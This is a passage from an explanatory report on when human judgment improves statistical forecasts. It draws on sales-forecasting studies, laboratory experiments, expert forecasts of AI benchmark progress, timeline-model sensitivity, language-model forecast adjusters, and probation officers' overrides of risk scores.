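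### The retailer's safety margin

The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the mean error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the company's forecasters were often estimating a stock level that demand had only a small chance of exceeding, rather than demand itself. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 as their forecast because it would cover all but the most extreme demand.

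The figures support that explanation. For the products whose forecasts the retailer's forecasters raised, the software's median error was zero, so there was no general shortfall to correct. Adding a margin to such forecasts moves them away from actual sales about half the time, and 50.6% of the retailer's upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. The same forecasters did well when they lowered forecasts, which suggests they did not lack skill.

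The raised figure was a bad forecast, but it might have been a sensible stock level. Sales stayed below it 83% of the time, which is the right level under the cost rule for safety margins if running one unit short costs about five times as much as storing one too many. But the retailer had never worked out what chance of running short it should accept, or checked whether the adjustments were leaving it with too much stock.

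The margin was also applied haphazardly. Staff raised only about one forecast in eighteen, so whether a product got the margin depended partly on whether anyone had looked at it. Other managers could easily have read the figures as the most likely level of sales. According to Fildes and colleagues, restocking systems assume unbiased forecasts, so a system that adds its own reserve would have added it on top of the forecasters' margin.

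Recording separate numbers for promotions and stock levels would have prevented most of this. The forecasters dealt with both in a single step, and Fildes and Goodwin note that people usually judge better when they split such a task into parts. The two parts of the retailer's adjustments can't be separated now, so nobody can tell how well its staff predicted the effect of a promotion.

### Later company records

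*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using one method. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though results differed between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments typically helped, especially large ones.

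The usual argument for adjusting is that people have information the model lacks. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that forecasters used such information effectively. Forecasters seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little bearing on future sales. But some inside knowledge can help. In a 1988 study by Edmundson and colleagues, summarised in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024), people who knew the particular products forecast significantly better, while knowledge of the industry alone did not help. The larger record still shows that forecasters can't assume their adjustments are good just because they have inside information.

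Forecasters can also make bad adjustments from good information. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) describes a study by Trapero and colleagues of a household-products manufacturer. Its forecasters knew about important promotions and made large adjustments for them, but they misjudged the promotions' effect and made the forecasts much less accurate. Large adjustments are therefore not reliably good, even though they did well at the four British companies.

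Past errors can be used to correct new adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets report that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. In a similar attempt in 2006, Fildes and colleagues used roughly the first 80% of each company's data to estimate how much weight to give the software's forecast and the staff's information, separately for upward and downward adjustments. They then applied those weights to the later data.

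The correction cut the mean error of the manufacturers' upward adjustments from 42.5% to 32.9%. The software alone had an error of 32.3%, so by this measure the correction only undid the harm the adjustments had caused. The error on downward adjustments fell only from 29.8% to 28.6%, because staff were already giving roughly the right weight to bad news. At the retailer, the correction cut the error on upward adjustments from 47.7% to 27.4%, which beat the software's 30.3%. The retailer's adjustments therefore contained some useful information, which the stock margin had hidden.

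### Averaging the model and the manager

A company without such records can use a simpler rule and give the statistical model's forecast and the manager's forecast a weight of 50% each. Blattberg and Hoch proposed this in 1990 after comparing the two kinds of forecast at five companies. According to Feddersen, the two were about equally good and a combination was better than either. The managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variation that the models had left unexplained.

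That figure helps to explain why equal weights work. Explaining 25% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the managers' adjustments and the needed corrections. If the adjustments also vary as much as the needed corrections, the half-slope condition implies that managers gain nothing by adjusting in full. Adjusting half as far, as equal weights do, reduces the mean squared error by a quarter.

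Averaging works best when the two forecasts go wrong for different reasons. If their errors are equally large and uncorrelated, the average has half the mean squared error of either. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 20%. Managers who forecast without seeing the model's forecast are more likely to make errors unrelated to the model's, and Blattberg and Hoch's rule is meant for independent forecasts. Staff at the four British companies saw the software's forecast first, so averaging amounted to halving their adjustments.

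Halving the adjustments gave mixed results there. In the later data, it reduced the manufacturers' mean error on raised forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1%, though discarding the adjustments would have reduced it further. On forecasts that the retailer had lowered, halving increased the error from 23.6% to 27.8%, because those adjustments were already too small on average. Halving every adjustment is a reasonable default for someone who has no record of past adjustments, but it ignores useful information once a record shows that adjustments in one direction are reliable and those in the other are not.

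### Economists and weather forecasters

Records of economic forecasts are harder to interpret, because economists rarely publish their models' unadjusted forecasts. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, studied predictions of American economic growth that economists gave to Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. Each prediction was for a quarter that had ended but whose growth figure the government had not yet published. Pedersen used the median prediction in place of the model's forecast and counted each economist's departure from it as judgment. By this measure, judgment improved accuracy for less than a third of the economists.

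This is weaker evidence against judgment than it sounds, because the median already contains the judgment of everyone in the group, and pooling forecasts usually removes some of their individual errors. Pedersen's result mainly shows that few economists could regularly beat the group. Stephen McNees had a better baseline in 1990 because he had access to unpublished material on the role of judgment in American forecasts. According to Pedersen's summary, McNees found that judgment generally improved accuracy but that forecasters tended to adjust too far.

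Forecasters can also predict too large a change from the present. Feddersen cites De Bondt and Thaler's 1990 finding that stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings were 54% too extreme one year ahead and 117% too extreme two years ahead. Actual changes were therefore about 65% as large as predicted over one year and 46% over two. Predicting a change is more accurate than predicting none when the actual change is more than half the predicted one, so the analysts probably did better than a forecast of no change at one year and worse at two.

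The economists Pedersen studied were also slow to change their minds. The government publishes a first growth estimate and then two revisions, and economists predict each one. Those whose predictions were above the median for the first estimate tended to stay above it for the revisions, despite seeing new data in between. Pedersen suggests they may have been anchoring on their earlier view.

Weather forecasters have a better chance to learn. The US Weather Prediction Center has long scored its forecasters and their computer models against measured rainfall. The forecasters improved on the raw output of individual models but did not beat the best statistically corrected model combinations. Their judgment helped while the models had errors that people could recognise, but it lost much of its advantage once statisticians systematically removed those errors.

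A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain learns the outcome the next day, in the same units as the forecast. In about three months she gets as many outcomes as Pedersen's economists got in 23 years, and nobody later revises the rainfall figures the way governments revise growth figures.

Frequent outcomes are not enough, however. The manufacturers' staff learned their sales every month, but their software made it hard to see past errors, and nobody could reliably reconstruct the reasons for old adjustments. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

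### Expert forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of benchmark scores have dates and clear outcomes, unlike most judgments about AI risk. In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

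Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, specialists had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI achieved, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not cautious about everything. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports a similar pattern in earlier forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

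A later group of 421 people, scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, did better. Most of them expected AI to overtake humans at every task within about 15 years.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
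| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that this score was already higher than the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement, so the overall forecast was accurate partly because of later answers. The forecasters' largest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons some of them gave and concluded that they had failed to extend the existing trend and had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

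They also greatly underestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion a year for three leading companies against an actual $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during the year, and it did. One outcome can't show that 30% was wrong, but according to Epoch AI, many had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help, and that doubt proved mistaken.

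The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys specialists, superforecasters and the public every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives forecasts from late 2025 of the best AI score on a set of 15 hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, though on such a small set that meant solving only five problems.

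Forecasts underestimated AI progress in mathematics even more. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The 60% forecast is compatible with an early solution, but even Todd, an optimist, estimated only a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027.

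### Judgment against the trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and the median did not beat the trend rule. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of which suited simple rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The comparisons are still the most direct test available of whether judgment adds anything to a trend.

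Extending a trend also takes judgment, because someone has to choose the trend. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time for AI time horizons at about 3.5 months, half the seven months that METR had first estimated. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding one kind of training so quickly.

LEAP's panellists made a similar choice, knowingly or not. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and doubling every seven months would give the same 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 3.5 months would give about 8 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours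 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The 8-hour figure is uncertain, since the faster rate comes from 50% time horizons and the 80% ones may grow differently. But Todd, who had forecast 6 hours, thought in October that this was on track. In early 2025 he had been unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two rates. That was a sensible response to his uncertainty, but the faster trend held, and those forecasts were too low on several benchmarks.

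Sales forecasters at the four British companies also gained little from adjusting against the latest movement in sales. Adjustments in the direction of the movement reduced the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 points after a fall.

The advice to distrust upward adjustments applies to sales forecasts but not to AI forecasts. Sales staff, whose colleagues wanted high numbers, forecast too high. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have mostly forecast too low, so marking down every high forecast of AI capability would have made most of their errors worse. Underestimating capability is also the more dangerous error in risk assessment, because it leaves people less time to prepare.

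Todd suggests correcting for the over-optimism of AI company heads by reading their forecasts of six months as six to 18 months. He fitted this rule to outcomes he already knew and chose which forecasts to discuss, so it needs testing on new predictions before anyone relies on it. The whole record also comes from years in which AI kept improving quickly, so it can't show whether experts would notice a real slowdown before it appeared in a trend line.

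### How an assumed bend moves a date

Small changes to a trend matter most in long-range forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the "automated coder" (the full automation of coding). One of its inputs is how the time horizon will grow. The "doubling difficulty growth factor" parameter sets whether each doubling is harder or easier than the one before.

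A simplified version shows why this matters so much. Suppose the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the one before it. Then *n* doublings take

$$T = d\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{1-g^n}{1-g}$$

months, or simply *nd* when *g* is 1. Going from a two-hour horizon to one of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes ten doublings. If the first takes four months, a straight trend (*g* = 1) gets there in 40 months. With *g* at 0.9 it takes 26 months, and with *g* at 1.1 it takes 64. At 0.9, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months.

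Early data can hardly distinguish these cases. The first three doublings would take 10.8, 12 or 13.2 months, and a measured time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling. Assuming a value of *g* is therefore a judgmental adjustment to the trend that nobody can check for years, and people may act on the forecast before then.

The real model measures difficulty in training resources instead of months and allows for AI speeding up research, so its dates do not follow this formula exactly, but it is just as sensitive to this parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing the parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and criticises the model for depending on it so heavily.

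Leaving the parameter out gives a straight line, which is the same as assuming that *g* is exactly 1, so it isn't a neutral choice. One reason to expect an upward bend eventually is that a system that could do everything people can do would be able to finish tasks of any length, so its time horizon would have no limit. This supports a value of *g* below 1 at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is.

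METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33. METR notes that a complex model can be more accurate, but also more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand. With fewer parameters, readers can more easily see which assumption produces the date, though the remaining assumptions may be just as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the modellers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A forecaster who publishes the dates for several values of *g*, including 1, lets readers see how much of the answer comes from the data.

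### The cases that forecasters choose

For any adjusted sales forecast, researchers can calculate what the error would have been without the adjustment. This tells them whether judgment helped in the cases that staff chose to adjust, but not how it would have done in the others.

The manufacturers' staff mostly changed forecasts that needed attention. The software's median error was about 20% on the forecasts they changed and 13.6% on those they left alone. They also missed some forecasts with very large errors, since the mean error on the untouched ones was 60.5%. If a manager had told them to review every forecast, they might have caught those or might have made more pointless changes, and the records are not enough to determine which.

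The same problem applies to the success of large adjustments. Staff made large changes when they had strong evidence, so ordering them to double their small changes would not make the small ones equally successful. To learn the effect of such a rule, researchers have to assign who adjusts which forecast and what information they get, as they can in a laboratory.

A forecast can also affect the outcome used to judge it. A company that lowers its sales forecast may stock too little to meet demand. Sales then come in low and the reduction looks accurate, which may have made the downward adjustments at all four companies look better than they were. A warning about AI risk can have the opposite effect. If a developer responds by adding safeguards, the predicted harm may never happen, and someone who compares the warning with events will count it as an overestimate.

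The survey's designers choose which AI benchmarks to ask about. They have little reason to include a test that AI has already mastered, so their questions favour tests with much room for improvement. The outcomes are also closely related, because one better model can raise scores on mathematics, programming and hacking at once. A forecaster who underestimated five benchmarks in the same year may have made one mistake about the general pace of progress, in which case the five misses are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they appear.

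## Laboratory experiments on how people adjust forecasts

Laboratory researchers usually generate a sales history from a formula, add random noise, and insert the effects of events such as promotions. Because they know the underlying demand and the true effect of each event, they can tell whether an adjustment was good or just lucky.

Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, varied how complex and noisy the series were, how noticeable and informative the clues about events were, and whether participants saw a statistical forecast. The statistical forecast helped in some conditions, but participants changed it when it was highly reliable and ignored it when it would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

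When forecasting sales for a special event, participants tended to copy the sales from the most similar past event. For example, if a promotion once raised sales from 200 units to 300 and normal sales have since grown to 250, copying gives a forecast of 300. Adding the promotion's effect of 100 units to the current statistical forecast of 250 gives 350.

People also trust their own first forecast too much. *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (Lim and O'Connor, 1995) reports three experiments in which participants made a forecast, saw a statistical one, and could then revise their own. Participants had considerable difficulty giving their own forecast less weight than the statistical one, and the problem grew over time. Decision-support software did not help. Feddersen notes that the study used "winner takes all" incentives, so this behaviour may have been partly sensible, since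 a participant who copies the statistical forecast is unlikely to beat everyone else. The result still suggests that a company that collects independent forecasts should average them by formula, because people who combine forecasts themselves will tend to favour their own.

### Distraction from a known average

In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion events*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2016) told 112 students that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. The students then forecast sales for 12 products about to be promoted. For each product, they saw the result of one earlier promotion and up to four statements about the new one, such as news that a celebrity endorsement had fallen through. The researchers had chosen the statements at random, so 50% was the best estimate every time.

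The students' median estimate was 30%, which implies sales of 1.3 times the normal level instead of 1.5 times, or 13% too low. They seem to have chosen a figure between the statistical forecast and the sales in the earlier promotion. Rewarding accuracy made no significant difference.

Sales forecasts were about 10% lower when all four statements were negative than when all four were positive. This response was defensible, because a celebrity or a doubled advertising budget might affect sales, and the students couldn't know that the statements were irrelevant. The low average is harder to defend, because positive and negative statements were equally common.

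### Reasons and similar cases

Goodwin (2000) tested three small changes to the forecasting procedure. Accuracy improved when participants had to explicitly request a change to the statistical forecast, and also when they had to record a reason. Asking them to enter the size of the change, instead of a new forecast, was less successful. According to a later summary in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011), requiring a reason reduced unnecessary adjustments without discouraging useful ones. Even asking "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes. These measures take almost no effort, so an AI evaluator could adopt them even if the benefit is small.

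A forecaster who has a good reason to adjust a forecast must still decide by how much. Hoch and Schkade's *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* (1996) found that people often recall one similar situation and make small changes to it. This works reasonably well when outcomes are highly predictable but poorly when they are not, because chance affects the outcome of any single case. Averaging four equally relevant cases with independent noise would halve the typical error from chance. Lee and colleagues (2007) tested software that found similar past promotions and estimated their average effect. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal report that the software improved accuracy.

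Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* tested a related procedure by asking experts to predict the decisions made by the parties in eight real conflicts. Experts listed similar cases, rated their similarity and noted their outcomes, and an administrator then derived the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts, who did little better than chance. The gain may have come partly from having the administrator, rather than the expert, derive the forecast. The task was also to choose among possible decisions, not to correct a number, so the 14-point gain can't be carried over to adjustments.

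### Splitting the judgment into parts

Judging each part of a forecast separately can help people who have no statistical forecast. In a 1990 study by Edmundson, summarised by Feddersen, software guided participants to identify the trend and then the seasonal pattern. Their forecasts were significantly better than those made by unstructured judgment and about as good as those from statistical methods.

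In Feddersen's own experiment, about 230 online participants reviewed two-week statistical sales forecasts for food products, which software had split into trend, weekly, yearly and event components. One group saw only the forecast, another also saw the components, and a third could edit most of the components directly. The groups' average errors were 7%, 5% and 8% higher, respectively, than the unadjusted model's, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

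Results varied most in the group that could edit the components. These participants left 38% of forecasts unchanged, compared with 14% in the group that saw no components, but some of their edits were very large. A single edit to the value for Mondays, for instance, changes every Monday in the forecast. Participants had no outside information and earned a bonus for improvements with no penalty for mistakes, so the experiment encouraged adjustments that were likely to fail. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against splitting a judgment into parts when the forecaster knows something about one of them.

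### Banning small changes

Goodwin and colleagues tested a ban on small adjustments with 130 business students in Sydney. Each student forecast 41 months of demand for one product, using one of four artificial series. Nine of those months had a promotion, and the students saw the estimated effects of similar past promotions. In seven other months they saw only rumours or managers' hunches.

One group could adjust forecasts freely. The software blocked a second group from making changes smaller than 31 or 51 units, depending on how noisy the series was. A third group received advice when they tried to adjust the forecast for a month without a promotion, or chose not to adjust it for a month with one. The table gives the average percentage error, measured against underlying demand before the researchers added noise.

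| Months | Unadjusted forecast | Free to adjust | Small changes banned | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumour | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| All | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The students who could adjust freely were good at allowing for promotions, but they lost the benefit by adjusting in other months. If they had adjusted only for promotions, their overall error would have been about 20.8%, lower than that of the unadjusted forecast. In rumour months they changed about half of the forecasts, and 70% of those changes failed to improve accuracy.

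The ban backfired because many students got around it by making a larger change. When the software blocked them in a rumour month, they did this two thirds of the time, and 79% of those larger changes failed to improve accuracy. The ban also discouraged useful adjustments. In promotion months, students under the ban tried to adjust 65% of forecasts, compared with 76% in the unrestricted group.

Students went ahead with more than three quarters of the adjustments the advice warned against, and accepted its suggestion to allow for a promotion only 48% of the time. They also thought companies would find the advice system less acceptable than the ban, rating the advice system 2.85 out of 5 and the ban 3.35.

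The harm from the ban is less clear when the researchers compare forecasts with actual demand, which includes noise. By that measure, the error was 25.4% with the ban, 25.1% without it, and 22.4% in the advice group. Comparing forecasts with underlying demand is a better test of skill, because nobody could have predicted the noise. But a company that cares about actual sales should expect a smaller difference than the table shows.

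A ban on small adjustments treats the size of an adjustment as a sign of whether there is a good reason for it. Size was also an unreliable guide in company records, where cancelling the manufacturers' smallest adjustments increased forecast error. A rule for AI evaluators could instead list acceptable reasons for a correction, such as a proven fault in the test, without restricting its size.

### Models that people may alter slightly

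People rely less on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to choose between an imperfect model's forecasts and their own, and rewarded them for accuracy. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference to their choice.

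People accept a small allowance almost as readily as a large one, so a small one is the better choice. Suppose a model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is 20 points and people's own forecasts have a typical error of 25. If people always use the full allowance and their changes are unrelated to the model's errors, an allowance of 2 points raises the model's typical error to 20.1, one of 5 to 20.6, and one of 10 to 22.4.

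Now suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the people would use a model they could not change and 70% would use one they could. With an allowance of 5 points, the mean squared error across everyone falls from about 513 to 485. With an allowance of 10, it rises to about 538, because the added error in the model's forecasts outweighs the benefit of more people using it.

Allowing small adjustments is worthwhile only if people are free to reject the model. In this example, an organisation that can require staff to use the unadjusted forecast would have a mean squared error of 400. Small adjustments can also be risky when a decision depends on a threshold. If an AI system scores one point above a danger threshold, an assessor who may subtract two points can reverse the decision.

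### Language models as adjusters

Researchers have begun to have language models adjust forecasts. *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared 123 people with five models on retail sales forecasts. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, while ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 were less accurate. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions, and a more advanced statistical forecast did not consistently help either group. The models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

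Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe a system developed at the travel company Trip.com. A language-model agent starts from a statistical forecast and can change it only through a few permitted operations. It must attach evidence and a confidence level to every change, and the original forecast stays on record. To prevent double counting, the agent is instructed to skip any event the forecast already reflects and not to adjust the same dates twice without separate evidence.

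The researchers tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. Over the nine days of the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, the agent's average error was 33%. The error was 263% for the starting forecast, which came from a general-purpose model called TimesFM, and 156% for Prophet, a statistical program that had holiday information.

Much of this gain came from correcting a poor starting forecast. TimesFM had missed the holiday slump, and the agent replaced its figures with the previous year's sales for the same holiday, which a simple rule could also have done.

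A longer test, covering 126 days and four holidays, gives better evidence of whether the agent adjusts forecasts only when it has reason to. The published figures imply that on the 106 days outside the holidays, the agent's average error was almost the same as TimesFM's. Unlike the students in Sydney, the agent changed the forecast where it had evidence of a holiday effect and left the ordinary days alone. Prophet's error on those ordinary days was about a quarter lower, so the agent would probably have done better with a different starting forecast.

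The evidence requirement may have produced this restraint, but Liao and colleagues did not run the agent without it. They also tested whether notes on its past errors helped the agent. The notes slightly increased the error in one week, from 12.4% to 13.2%, and reduced it in the next, from 8.0% to 5.2%. Two weeks on one route are too few to show whether the agent learns from its past errors.

### From students to professionals

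Working professionals make some of the same mistakes as students. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal repeated their promotion experiment with 30 executives, showing some the result of an earlier promotion and others the statements. Both groups responded to this uninformative material. The executives who saw an earlier promotion gave a median estimate of 40%, closer to the correct 50% than the students' 30%. With so few people, the shortfall from 50% was not statistically significant.

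Experience seems to help most when sales are hard to predict. Feddersen summarises a 1992 study by Sanders and Ritzman in which experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical forecast on stable series and better on highly variable ones. Students forecasting artificial series don't have this kind of experience.

The habit of responding to weak information carries over from the laboratory to companies better than the direction of a bias does. Participants in the promotion experiments forecast too low, whereas staff at the British manufacturers were too optimistic when they raised forecasts. Participants were offered a voucher for an accurate forecast, but they were not under pressure to please a sales director. They may also have felt that they were supposed to adjust, since entering 50% every time would have looked like a lack of effort, although some company forecasters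 seem to feel the same obligation.

Laboratory experiments can also make judgment look less useful than it is. *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018) notes that in most studies, researchers remove the effects of unusual events from the data before computing the statistical forecasts. Companies often use cruder forecasts, which leave more errors for people to correct. In Feddersen's experiment, adjustments improved average accuracy only for products where the model did worse than a simple smoothing method.

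Average results also don't show how much people differ. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2007), in *The process of using a forecasting support system*, found that users had very different strategies for choosing and adjusting forecasts, but that each user was consistent across twenty series. An organisation that keeps a separate record for each assessor may therefore learn whose adjustments to use in full, shrink or ignore.

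## Overrides of risk scores in medicine, courts and hiring

Judges, probation officers and recruiters often receive a person's risk score with a recommended action, which they are free to override. Courts and employers record much of what happens afterwards. Researchers have used those records to check whether people who override the recommendations make better decisions than they would by following them, and in one case to find out which people do.

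### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. In statistical prediction, explicit rules put the person in a class, and the forecast is how often people in that class have done what is being predicted. In clinical prediction, a professional studies the person and forms an opinion. Meehl favoured the statistical method, and so have most later reviewers, according to *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007).

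Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that statistical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than professionals' judgment. Depending on the analysis, the statistical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the other half or so, there was little difference. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper to use, and it always gives the same answer to the same data.

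These studies do not settle whether professionals should be free to override a formula. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the two methods as rival ways of combining the same data, each producing a prediction for every person. But someone who overrides a formula sees its predictions first, accepts most of them, and may know things that are not in the data. Suppose a formula is right about 80 patients in 100 and a doctor working alone is right about 70. If she overrides the formula for five patients and is right about four of them, the total rises to 83, so her overrides improve the results even though she is less accurate than the formula when she works alone.

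Research on overrides came much later than research comparing human judgment with statistical formulas. In 2007, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon reviewed 79 samples of sexual offenders but left out adjusted scores because too few studies had examined them.

### The broken-leg exception

Meehl accepted one kind of override, based on a fact that is too rare to have affected the data behind a formula but makes the outcome nearly certain. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

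An override needs a very strong reason, and few facts provide one. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, overriding yes-or-no predictions helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a formula is right about 900 of 1,000 people, and a professional overrides 100 of its 1,000 predictions. She has some skill at spotting its errors, so 30 of those 100 predictions are wrong, which is three times the formula's usual error rate. Her overrides correct 30 predictions and spoil 70, so the number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 860.

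### Probation officers and reoffending scores

Probation services score people on factors such as criminal history, employment and drug use, and use the score to decide how closely to supervise them. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues studied overrides in the American federal system and summarised earlier Canadian work, including Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo's *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (2012) and Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018).

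| Study | People | Share overridden | Overrides that raised the risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 | 16.5% | 90% |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |

In all three studies, the risk levels predicted reoffending less well after the overrides. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, from Ontario, generally found the same, and 94% of the overrides it examined raised the risk level. Excessive caution can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because most of the overrides in Guay and Parent's study lowered the risk level.

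Reviews have found no gain in accuracy from overriding risk scores for sexual reoffending. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021), Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 update of their review found three studies of overrides, all showing a loss of accuracy. *Years of Predicting Dangerously* covers five studies and reports no gain and often a loss. Individual studies can be weak, however. *Adjusted actuarial assessment of sex offenders* examined 383 overrides and found a slight loss that was not statistically significant, but only 19 of the men were known to have committed another sexual offence.

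In Cohen and colleagues' much larger sample, overrides made the risk levels less accurate. The original score had sorted people well, even among those whose level officers later changed. Within two years, 7% of those at the low level had a new arrest, compared with 19% at low/moderate and 28% at moderate. After the overrides, the moderate and high levels had the same arrest rate, 16.9%. A common measure of sorting is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. It fell from 0.67 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

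Much of that loss came from a policy that let officers move people convicted of sex offences to the top level whatever their score. For this group the measure fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The policy worked more like a safety margin than a judgment about each person, and arrests for any crime are a poor test of a rule aimed at sexual offences. The overrides that officers made for their own reasons are a better test of judgment, and they lowered the measure less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

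The officers' stated reasons suggest double counting. A quarter of these discretionary overrides cited drug or alcohol problems and a tenth cited criminal history. The score already includes both, so neither is the kind of missing information that could justify an override.

Raising people's risk levels might still make sense if missing a reoffender is much worse than supervising someone needlessly, but a service can also be more cautious by lowering the score required for close supervision. Officers moved 17,001 people to the top level, and about 2,870 of them had a new arrest. If the service had instead filled those places with the people who had the highest original levels among everyone whose level was overridden, the group would have included about 3,390 people with a new arrest.

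Helmus concludes that professionals should never override a risk score. That seems too strict, since it would forbid an override even in a true broken-leg case, such as a man who has become severely paralysed since he was scored. Helmus does accept professional judgment where no score has been validated, as for women who have committed sexual offences. An AI evaluator is in a similar position when applying a test designed for older models to a new kind of model.

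### Outcomes that nobody sees

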